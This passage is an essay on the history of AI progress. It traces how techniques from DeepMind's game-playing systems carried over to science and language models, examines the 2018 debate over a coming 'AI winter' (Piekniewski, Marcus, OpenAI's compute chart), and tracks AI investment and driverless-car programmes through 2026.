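Her argument is less convincing as a forecast. She listed holding a conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the next year.

### What carried over from the games

DeepMind's defenders can accept that a trained Go network is useless outside Go. They argue that the method carried over, and that the games were therefore a good place to develop techniques for harder problems. The evidence for this varies a lot between examples.

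Protein structure is the most famous example but one of the weakest. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain. It came first in an international contest in 2018. In 2020 a new version, AlphaFold 2, matched laboratory measurements closely enough that the organisers considered the main problem largely solved. But AlphaFold 2 did not use self-play or tree search. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out, plus some of its own confident predictions. Like AlphaGo, it was made by DeepMind, used deep networks and competed in a contest with a clear score. But protein structure resembled *Jeopardy!* more than Go, because a large store of correct answers already existed.

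In 2018 Marwin Segler and colleagues used neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search, the combination AlphaGo had used to play Go, to plan how to make molecules. Their program worked backwards from the target molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. It solved almost twice as many problems as an older search method and ran about thirty times faster.

DeepMind also applied the method to mathematics. In 2022 it turned the search for quicker ways to multiply grids of numbers into a one-player game and trained a version of AlphaZero, called AlphaTensor, to play it. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of ones and zeros (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0) with 47 multiplications. The previous best, from 1969, was 49. DeepMind's AlphaProof then applied the approach to proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An unfinished proof is like a position in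 a game, a step of reasoning is a move, and the program wins when its finished proof passes the check. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

Part of this work was to create reliable ways to score results where none existed. In mathematics, Lean can reliably check whether a formal proof is correct. For tasks where no rule can supply a score, OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgment in 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. They then trained a second network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the score. OpenAI later applied this method to written answers to make its language models more helpful, training them with PPO, the algorithm it had used for Dota 2.

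Researchers also used methods from games to train language models to reason. Papers on the subject, such as *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), cite AlphaZero. Citations alone are weak evidence, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training procedure in detail. It gave a language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning, and its score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

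DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search and gave it up. A chess player picks from a few dozen moves, but a language model can continue a sentence in so many ways that the search became unmanageable. DeepSeek also could not train a network to judge reliably whether a half-finished argument was going well. Learning from a clear score carried over to language, but AlphaGo's search did not, at least in that attempt.

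DeepSeek's model had also gained its general knowledge beforehand from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. Mitchell's argument holds up well on this point, because no amount of further work on Go would have produced a program that could discuss cancer treatment.

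## The 2018 argument that progress had stalled

In 2018 the methods behind AlphaGo had not yet spread to language models, and several critics thought deep learning was running out of new successes. Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in a blog post on 28 May, *AI winter is well on its way*. The post got nearly a quarter of a million views in five months, and Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC covered it.

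Piekniewski argued that image recognition had stopped improving, that game-playing programs won because of vast compute and a perfect simulator, that driverless cars were failing on public roads, and that leading researchers were losing their enthusiasm. These four arguments vary widely in strength. He compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which will almost certainly come, though no one can say when.

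### What OpenAI's chart measured

Much of Piekniewski's evidence came from a chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published twelve days earlier. The chart gives estimates of how much computation went into training well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero in 2017. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations a second for a whole day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations.

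OpenAI estimated the compute used to train systems such as AlexNet by counting operations. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training images 90 times, for a total of 108 million passes. Each pass took about 1.5 billion operations, or 4.5 billion including the calculation of corrections to the weights. That comes to about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, a little over half of one percent of a petaflop/s-day. As a check, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, assumed the chips were busy a third of the time, and got nearly the same answer. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the largest system used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

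| System | What it did | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Image recognition | 0.0058 | 1 |
| VGG (2014) | Image recognition | 0.098 | 17 |
| ResNet (2015) | Image recognition | 0.117 | 20 |
| Google's translation network (2016) | Translation | 79 | 14,000 |
| Xception (2016) | Image recognition | 5.0 | 860 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 1,860 | 320,000 |

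OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. The first version of its post gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). If compute had doubled every two years, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold over the same period. Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

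### Why people read the chart in opposite ways

The chart shows only what went into training, not how well the systems performed, so readers had to supply their own measure of performance to compare the two.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that in many areas more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, and that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than existing ones. Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology.

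Piekniewski looked at the same points and asked how much the extra compute had improved results. VGG and ResNet had improved on AlexNet with about 20 times its compute. Xception used far more and was only slightly better. He concluded that image recognition had more or less saturated at 100 times AlexNet's compute, and that further gains came from tweaking network design.

Both readings can fit the same curve. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of a system's errors, a system that starts with a 10 percent error rate reaches 6.4 percent with 100 times the compute and about 3 percent with 300,000 times. This is steady improvement for each tenfold increase, but it looks like a stall to someone who expects 1,000 times the compute to make a system 1,000 times as capable, as Piekniewski's questions implied.

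The image results were also weaker evidence of a stall than Piekniewski supposed. In 2012 the winner of the ImageNet contest failed to put the right label among its top five guesses for about 15 percent of the images. By 2015 the winner failed on under 4 percent, which left little room for improvement. Piekniewski called ImageNet "effectively solved" but said that vision was not. A nearly solved benchmark can't show whether systems are still getting better at seeing, so he needed a harder test on which scores had stopped rising.

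He gave better evidence in a follow-up on 6 June, *AI winter addendum* (2018). It listed new papers in which image recognition networks failed on pictures that had been rotated, shifted slightly or changed by a single pixel. For another paper, researchers collected new pictures to match CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and every network they tried did worse on these than on the originals. These results show that test scores had overstated how reliable the networks were. But the researchers who collected the new pictures also found that newer networks lost less accuracy than older ones, so the progress between them was real.

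Piekniewski's argument depended most on a claim about data. He wrote that extra compute helps little without at least ten times as many training examples, and that in practice only game simulators could supply them. Google's translation network, which was on the chart, was an exception because it had learned from a huge stock of existing translations. He conceded only that Google Translate had arguably improved.

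A bigger exception arrived in November 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that trains on a task a computer can generate from any collection of text, so nobody has to label the examples. According to VentureBeat, BERT built on the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced the year before. OpenAI had put the original Transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than VGG, and listed it in an appendix of results that needed only modest compute. The design behind later language models was therefore missing from the chart under debate.

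Piekniewski's argument about games was stronger. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day, and few real tasks have a simulator that allows this. *AI winter - update* (October 2018) also cited OpenAI's defeat at Dota 2 and the still unsolved Montezuma's Revenge, but programs succeeded at both games within months.

### How long could compute keep growing?

Some people accepted OpenAI's figures but still expected a slowdown because of cost. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero's experiments at about $10 million. Compute was growing tenfold a year while its price fell much more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four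 years. In five or six years it would reach $200 billion, or 1 percent of US output, which is about what the Manhattan Project cost at its peak. Even with much cheaper specialised chips, he expected the trend to last at most ten years. On these figures, a private company could not afford to continue the trend for Brockman's five more years.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew the gloomier conclusion that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each unit of it produced. He pointed out that researchers in other sciences treat rapidly rising inputs as a warning. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending grows exponentially while new drugs arrive at a steady rate. Garfinkel thought that AI might turn out to be different, but that anyone who said so should explain why.

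Carey and Garfinkel were right to doubt the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the largest system of 2020, used at most about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, while the trend would have required several hundred times as much. Yet GPT-3 could do many things with language that no earlier system could, so growth in compute can slow sharply without a stall in ability.

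OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that compute for the leading systems had doubled about every two years until 2012, with little sign of either winter. The data cover only systems that learn, and leave out the expert systems that attracted most of the money in the 1980s, so this steady growth may not mean that winters matter less than people think.

### Researchers' tweets

To show that enthusiasm was fading, Piekniewski counted how often Andrew Ng, one of deep learning's best-known promoters, posted on Twitter. Ng averaged 0.80 tweets a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in the first months of 2018 (about 38 tweets). He had also slowed to 0.32 a day in 2015, just before his busiest year. In 2018 he was starting several companies, which could by itself explain the drop.

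Piekniewski also noted that Yann LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, and that prominent researchers were courting the governments of Canada and France. He took these signs, which he called "body language", to mean that corporate interest was winding down. The governments' interest could equally have been a sign of a boom.

Conference attendance is a better measure, and it pointed the other way. The field's main conference, then called NIPS, was oversold in May and sold out within minutes later that year. Piekniewski reported this but said it didn't contradict him, because hype is a lagging indicator that stays high until investors panic. He may have been right about how bubbles burst, but his reasoning meant that neither a quiet researcher nor a full conference could be evidence against his forecast.

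### Driverless cars in 2018

Piekniewski thought the winter would begin with driverless cars. In June, replying to readers who had objected that AI was now making money, he wrote that the amount people had invested mattered more than current profits, because it determined how large a return they expected. The largest investments, he argued, were in fully driverless cars. This is the best part of his case, because expert systems had also saved some of their owners a lot of money, and their market still collapsed.

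According to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021.

Tesla had been selling a "full self-driving" option since late 2016, to be switched on by a later software update. Musk had promised that one of its cars would drive itself from coast to coast by the end of 2017, but the drive never took place. In February 2018 he said that Tesla could have done it with code written specially for that route, but that this would not have been a general solution. He was right, and such a drive would have had the same flaw as the 1954 translation demonstration. In May, by Piekniewski's account, Tesla's Autopilot could not stop at an intersection, recognise a traffic light or get round a roundabout.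 In August Musk said that the drive was no longer a priority, and in October Tesla removed the option from its order page, saying that it was confusing.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. In a preliminary report that May, federal accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact. The software labelled her an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and determined that the car needed to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before impact. To avoid erratic stops, Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control and relied on the human operator to intervene, but the system gave the operator no warning.

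Piekniewski objected that the software spent seconds trying to identify the object ahead when it only needed to avoid hitting it. People swerve first, using reflexes that evolved long before cars, and work out what they saw afterwards. That is a fair criticism of Uber's design, and it fits Moravec's paradox. But engineers had chosen to disable automatic emergency braking. The crash is better evidence that Uber was testing on public roads too early than that deep learning had stopped improving.

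He also cited the reports that companies testing in California must file on disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the computer. In the reports for 2017, Nvidia's car couldn't go ten miles without one. Nvidia had promoted "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering, and Piekniewski doubted that anyone still believed in it. Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in the field, averaged about 5,600 miles between disengagements. The measure is crude because companies decide what to report and where to drive, and a car on empty roads will look better than one in a city centre.

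Even so, the trend was discouraging. Waymo had averaged about 5,100 miles between disengagements the year before, so its rate of disengagements fell by only about 8 percent. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said that launching in the early 2020s would require interventions to fall by more than 60 percent every year. By his account, they fell by 20 percent in some years and by single digits in others. At 20 percent a year, it takes about four years to match a single 60 percent cut, and at 5 percent it takes about 18.

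Several readers told Piekniewski that he had ignored Waymo, which planned to buy up to 60,000 vans and was testing cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. He replied that those cars kept to quiet streets with a 25 mph limit and good phone reception, so that staff could watch them remotely. In October he cited a press investigation that found Waymo's cars struggled to merge onto freeways and turn left. Someone familiar with the company said the cars sometimes went a whole day without a driver stepping in, but on other days "the edge cases are endless". Waymo opened a paid ride service in the Phoenix suburbs in December, with safety drivers still in the cars.

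Other companies were doing worse. Reuters reported that Cruise, owned by General Motors, had trouble telling whether objects were moving, and a source at General Motors said nothing was on schedule. Uber slowed its car programme and dropped its self-driving trucks. Klaus Froehlich, a BMW board member, said everyone in the industry was increasingly nervous about wasting billions.

By the end of 2018, carmakers had promised more than they could deliver, but it was less clear that this would bring down the rest of AI. Piekniewski admitted that Google could pay for its cars for as long as it had money, and the sponsors in earlier winters had been much easier to discourage. He had also predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists willing to invest in AI. But venture investment in AI start-ups rose by over 70 percent in 2018, the year Herzberg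 died, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the education company Ng founded.

### Marcus's ten concerns

Piekniewski's evidence came mostly from companies and test scores. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, based his case on how the networks learn. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018), released at the start of January, listed ten concerns about deep learning.

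Four of Marcus's criticisms concern how networks handle input unlike their training data. Deep learning needs huge numbers of examples, what it learns transfers poorly to new situations, it assumes that the world stays the same, and it is easy to fool. Marcus cited an experiment on programs that answer questions about a short text. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a player in a fictional "Champ Bowl" to a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks, a program that had answered correctly gave the wrong name. Across 16 such programs, added sentences of this kind cut average accuracy from 75 percent to 36 percent.

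Another four of Marcus's criticisms concern knowledge and reasoning. He argued that deep learning has no natural way to represent how clauses nest within a sentence, and that it struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid. He also argued that it makes little use of existing knowledge, such as Newton's laws, and does not separate causes from correlations. A network could learn that taller children know more words, for example, but would have no means of representing that both come from growing up. He gave examples of questions he thought deep learning could not answer, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

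The other two are about engineering. Nobody can tell why a network gave an answer by reading its weights, and a system that works in one setting is not guaranteed to work in another.

Marcus thought many of these problems had a single source, which he illustrated with an experiment from the 1990s. He trained small networks to repeat a number, so that 12 in gave 12 out, with each number written in binary digits. He used only even numbers for training. The networks then handled new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, answering 14 when given 15. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the output unit for the last digit had only ever learned to stay off. The network had learned a separate response for each digit instead of the general rule "copy the input", which a person sees at once.

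The experiment clearly shows that fitting the examples is different from learning the rule. It is weaker evidence about the deep networks of 2018, which were far larger and had designs that let them apply the same operation at every position in the input. Marcus granted that one such design, convolution, solves a version of the problem for objects that move around in an image, but he denied that there was any general solution.

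### The replies, and Marcus's answer

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, replied to Marcus's article within days in ten tweets. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) summarizes the main points. Dietterich called the article disappointing and said that networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output. A translation network represents a sentence in memory before writing it in the other language, and it did this better than anything from symbolic AI. He also thought Marcus had played down ImageNet by calling its thousand categories a "very finite" world.

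LeCun said Dietterich was exactly right and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label every training example. He said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

LeCun's point about labels was the important one, because several of the ten concerns, above all the need for large amounts of data, are much less serious if a network can learn from unlabelled data. Marcus had considered LeCun's proposal for a network that watches video and tries to predict the next frame, but concluded that it would still need masses of data and would not advance open-ended inference. Piekniewski, one of deep learning's harshest critics, agreed with LeCun on the direction. He had named predicting everything a system perceives as the first step out of deep learning's troubles. Language models apply the same idea to text, learning by predicting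 the next word.

The argument resumed in November, after Yoshua Bengio told an interviewer that researchers needed to extend deep learning to reasoning and to learning about causes. Marcus welcomed this as a move towards his own position. LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning, and that someone who did not develop algorithms had no right to criticize it. Marcus answered in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, an essay in *Nautilus* (2018). He wrote that he had used deep learning in his own company and thought it a terrific tool for recognizing things, but he objected to the belief that it could reach general intelligence by itself with more time and data. He wanted to combine it with symbolic AI because he thought rules and variables were good at the abstract reasoning that networks did badly.

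Dietterich had also argued that nobody knew the limits of deep learning. Marcus conceded that there was no formal proof of any limits, but he thought the evidence of failures was strong enough to suggest some. One new paper showed that good image recognition networks could mistake a school bus lying on its side for a snowplow, apparently because snowplows often appear on snowy roads.

Marcus was right about the failures of 2018, and LeCun did not address them by dismissing his right to speak. The weak point in Marcus's argument was inferring from networks' poor performance that they need symbols to do better. In the same essay he wrote that deep learning had no obvious way of taking in basic facts, such as that dogs have noses, but language models soon learned such facts from ordinary text. He has not given up the argument, and in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same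 fundamental challenges*, he reviewed a later set of his claims and marked several of them "still true".

### Critics who wanted new ideas

Of these critics, only Piekniewski forecast a winter outright. Marcus named another winter as one of the biggest risks of hype, and warned of a sharp fall in popularity and funding if driverless cars disappointed. But his largest fear was that researchers would spend too long refining one limited kind of program and neglect riskier ideas. Others whom journalists and bloggers cited as evidence of a coming winter had made more limited claims.

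François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the deep learning software Keras, said in December 2017 that vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. In 2018 he tweeted that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, but he thought progress was the slowest in five years. If he was right, progress per researcher had fallen sharply, which resembles Garfinkel's point about compute. But he gave no measure of progress to support this impression. He concluded that it was "time for something new".

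Geoffrey Hinton's doubts attracted the most attention because he had helped to invent backpropagation, the procedure that trains the networks. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of it and that his view was to "throw it all away and start again" (quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, 2017). Other scientists at the same conference thought that backpropagation still had a central role. Marcus reports that Hinton objected to the method because it depended on labelled data, and people don't learn that way. Piekniewski interpreted Hinton's remarks as an admission that the whole approach was probably a dead end.

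Hinton wanted a better algorithm than backpropagation, but he did not predict that backpropagation would stop working. In December 2018 he told VentureBeat that relying on vast computation "doesn't really appeal to me" and that researchers needed better insights. In the same interview he praised the Transformer, which is trained with backpropagation. By June 2026 he was warning that people were creating beings much smarter than themselves (Lichtenberg 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*).

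That interview was largely about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as the game systems did. Hinton called the reward signal "wimpy", because it comes rarely and carries little information, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, agreed that his systems could not efficiently transfer knowledge from one task to another.

Marcus also cited work by Peter Henderson and colleagues, who ran one reinforcement learning program ten times on the same task, changing only the random numbers it started from. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the averages differed enough to look like the results of two different programs. A new method that beat an old one over a few runs might therefore only have been lucky. Other researchers trained a program on the Atari game Breakout, and it failed when they moved the paddle slightly or put a wall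 in the middle of the screen. These results are good evidence that some of the reported progress was unreliable, though they don't show that progress had stopped.

Judea Pearl, whose work on probability had changed AI in the 1990s, argued that machines that learn without a model of cause and effect could never reach human-level intelligence. In April 2018 Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, complained in an essay excerpted by DeLong (2018) that public discussion covered only a narrow part of the field. In November Melanie Mitchell wrote that she had seen earlier forecasts of imminent human-level AI fail and was certain that the latest would fail too, in a passage that Gelman (2018) put in the title of a blog post. None of the three predicted a loss of funding in these statements, and someone can think that human-level AI is a long way off and still expect funding to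 continue.

### Those who saw no winter

Some people thought the pessimism was as exaggerated as the hype. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, said the claim that deep learning was overhyped was itself overhyped. In January 2018, a writer at The Next Web replied to Marcus that enthusiastic journalists would not ruin the field, and that it made little sense to spread fear about a whole branch of research just because it didn't serve some experts' aims.

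Hinton gave the most substantial reply in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of conversations with AI researchers published that November. He said that when people overhyped AI in the past, including backpropagation in the 1980s, they expected great things and didn't get them. This time, he argued, AI had already done great things, so it could not all be hype.

Piekniewski had answered this in advance. He accepted that deep learning had real uses, mainly image search and speech recognition, but said that they were almost three years old and that investors had paid for much more. Hinton's argument shows that deep learning would survive as a useful technology, as databases did and expert-system shells did not. Neither argument rules out that investors would lose money on driverless cars while other uses of deep learning kept growing.

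## Whether money and interest fell after 2018

Piekniewski expected investors to lose patience with AI, starting with driverless cars. Investment did fall in 2022 and 2023, starting four years after his post, and several driverless car companies closed or were sold between 2020 and 2024.

### Investment since 2015

The longest consistent series of AI investment figures comes from Stanford HAI, which uses the data firm Quid's records of deals. It counts only deals and share sales, so it leaves out what Google or Microsoft spend on their own laboratories and data centres. Its private investment figures also exclude Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

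The table sets this series beside attendance at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference (called NIPS until 2018).

| Year | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Change on the year before | NeurIPS attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | 3,852 |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | 5,231 |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | 8,008 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | 8,648 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 22,823 (online) |
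| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 17,091 (online) |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 15,390 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 16,382 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 19,756 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | 26,382 |

Investment in AI more than quadrupled in the three years after 2018. It then fell, but at its low point in 2023 it was still nearly twice the 2019 total. More than half of the fall between 2021 and 2023 came from mergers and acquisitions, which dropped from $175 billion to $82 billion. Private investment, which includes venture capital, fell less steeply, from $145 billion to $104 billion.

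These revised figures differ a good deal from the ones that made the news. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023) put private investment in 2022 at $91.9 billion, down 26.7 percent. The 2026 edition gives $113 billion for the same year, down 22 percent. The first published figure for 2023 was $95.99 billion, according to AIwire (2024). Private investment fell for a second year in 2023, although the original figures for 2022 and 2023 show a small rise.

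### Why investment fell in 2022

Private investment in AI dropped 35.5 percent in the United States and 41.3 percent in China, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023), and investors made fewer deals and backed fewer new companies. IEEE Spectrum (2023) reported that the reason for the fall was unclear. Ray Perrault, who co-directed the AI Index, told the magazine that investment in start-ups of every kind had dropped that year, but that his team had not been able to determine whether AI had done better or worse than the rest.

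AI funding probably held up a little better than venture funding across all industries, which fell by about 35 percent in 2022 according to Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-ups. The comparison is rough because Crunchbase counts deals differently from the source of the AI figures, but it doesn't suggest that investors had turned against AI in particular.

Interest rates are the most likely common cause. Central banks raised them sharply in 2022, and any profits a start-up makes are usually years away. At an interest rate of 1 percent, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $90 today. At 5 percent, it is worth about $61. Higher rates therefore reduce the value of any company whose profits are expected far in the future, regardless of its technical progress.

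### Conferences, papers and job advertisements

An AI winter also requires a fall in interest. NeurIPS attendance dropped by a third between 2020 and 2022, but the 2020 and 2021 meetings were held online during the pandemic, so people could attend without paying to fly. According to Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), such changes of format make years hard to compare. The 2022 meeting, held in New Orleans, still drew more people than the last one before the pandemic. The 2025 figures come from NeurIPS (2025), which counted registrations, about nine in ten of them for in-person attendance.

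The 2018 meeting sold out within minutes, so attendance also depends on the size of the hall. Paper submissions have no such limit. According to Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, researchers submitted 3,240 papers to the conference in 2017, 4,856 in 2018, 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Some of that growth may reflect pressure to publish rather than enthusiasm, but submissions would not have grown this much in a shrinking field.

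The papers' subjects changed too. Senator searched the proceedings of the AAAI conference, another large annual meeting, for titles that mention large language models. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The same conference never had more than a few dozen papers on expert systems in any year of the 1980s.

The evidence from hiring is slightly more mixed. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), using data from the firm Lightcast, found that the share of US online job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 1.7 percent in 2021 to 1.9 percent in 2022, the year that investors retreated. The next edition revised the 2022 figure to 2.0 percent and reported a fall to 1.6 percent in 2023, when technology companies were laying off staff. By 2025 the share had reached 2.6 percent.

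### The winter in driverless cars

Driverless cars came much closer to a winter. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In July 2019 Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, postponed the service it had planned to open in San Francisco by the end of that year. Ford postponed its promised service from 2021 to 2022.

Then the sales and closures began.

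- **March 2020:** Starsky Robotics, which was developing driverless trucks, announced that it was closing. Its founder wrote that supervised machine learning had not lived up to the hype.
- **June 2020:** Amazon agreed to buy Zoox for a reported $1.2 billion or so, well under half its valuation two years earlier.
- **December 2020:** Uber handed its self-driving division to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in the buyer as part of the deal.
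- **April 2021:** Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million.
- **October 2022:** Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which then shut down. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

Cruise looked like the exception for a time. The California Public Utilities Commission approved its driverless passenger service on 2 June 2022, six months before its rival Waymo applied (CPUC, 2026). In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

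This industry met most of the definition of a winter. Sponsors had expected a product by about 2020, and when it didn't arrive, many withdrew over the next few years. Piekniewski was right about that, but he also expected the disappointment to spread to the rest of AI. Instead, total investment in AI more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, while the car companies were selling up.

One sponsor, Google's parent company Alphabet, kept funding Waymo, which was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. Waymo (2025) reported more than 14 million trips in 2025, over three times the 2024 total. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a new investment of $16 billion, about twice what private investors had put into driverless vehicle start-ups in all of 2025. By late March it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week with more than 3,000 cars, according to Oh (2026).

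### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo publishes its own weekly totals, but California also requires it to file detailed reports. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed the filings for the third quarter of 2026 and found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September. That is about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Passengers paid for about 96 percent of its California rides in 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*.

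The same filings also show that rides over the whole quarter fell 3 percent from the previous one, and that the cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles, so people are still part of the system. This rate isn't comparable to the 5,600 miles between disengagements that Waymo reported for 2017, because remote help is different from a driver taking the wheel. Reported collisions, which include any contact, however minor, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

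Other companies in the United States were far behind Waymo. Waymo was the only company that reported under California's driverless deployment programme for the second quarter of 2026, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* (2026). Tesla runs its California service under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, and an official at the regulator said it was not an autonomous service. Zoox gave its first paid rides that summer, in Las Vegas, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go operates on a similar scale to Waymo. Baidu said the service had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

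Freeways remained a problem for Waymo. It stopped using them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It resumed freeway driving at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). These incidents lend some support to a 2018 remark that Waymo's "edge cases are endless".

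Waymo had also said in December 2025 that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. A year later it was operating in 15 markets, but the latest figure was still the "more than 500,000" it had announced in the spring, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. So the industry still misses its dates, but it now carries millions of passengers a month, whereas in 2018 Waymo's paid service still had safety drivers.

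### Later forecasts of a winter

Warnings of a winter continued after Piekniewski's. The BBC's *Researchers*, published in January 2020, asked whether one was near. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at Sheffield, preferred the phrase "AI autumn". Verena Rieser, who worked on conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, spoke of "a general feeling of plateau", and Gary Marcus said people were increasingly realising that current techniques could go only so far. Edward Grefenstette, of Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that more data and compute would not suit every problem and that systems had to learn more from less. That March, the research news site AIhub (2020) asked seven specialists to discuss the same fear.

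About three months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was better mainly because it was much larger. Corporate investment more than doubled that year. Rieser's own subject, conversation, changed the most over the next three years. The people the BBC interviewed worked in the field and knew its mood at first hand, so their mistake is a good reason to be careful about relying on moods.

Marcus returned to the argument in March 2022 with an essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Researchers had measured scaling laws, formulas for how a model's errors fall as its size, data and compute grow, and many expected them to bring much more progress. Marcus replied that the laws were only observed patterns that might stop holding, and that they described how well a model predicts words rather than how well it understands them. As before, he wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic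 AI.

Of the later warnings, Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was the one that came just before a real fall in investment. But investors were reacting to interest rates, not to the limits on ability that the essay described. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the essay. The essay's more careful point, that a lower prediction error does not guarantee reliability, has held up better than the claim in its title.

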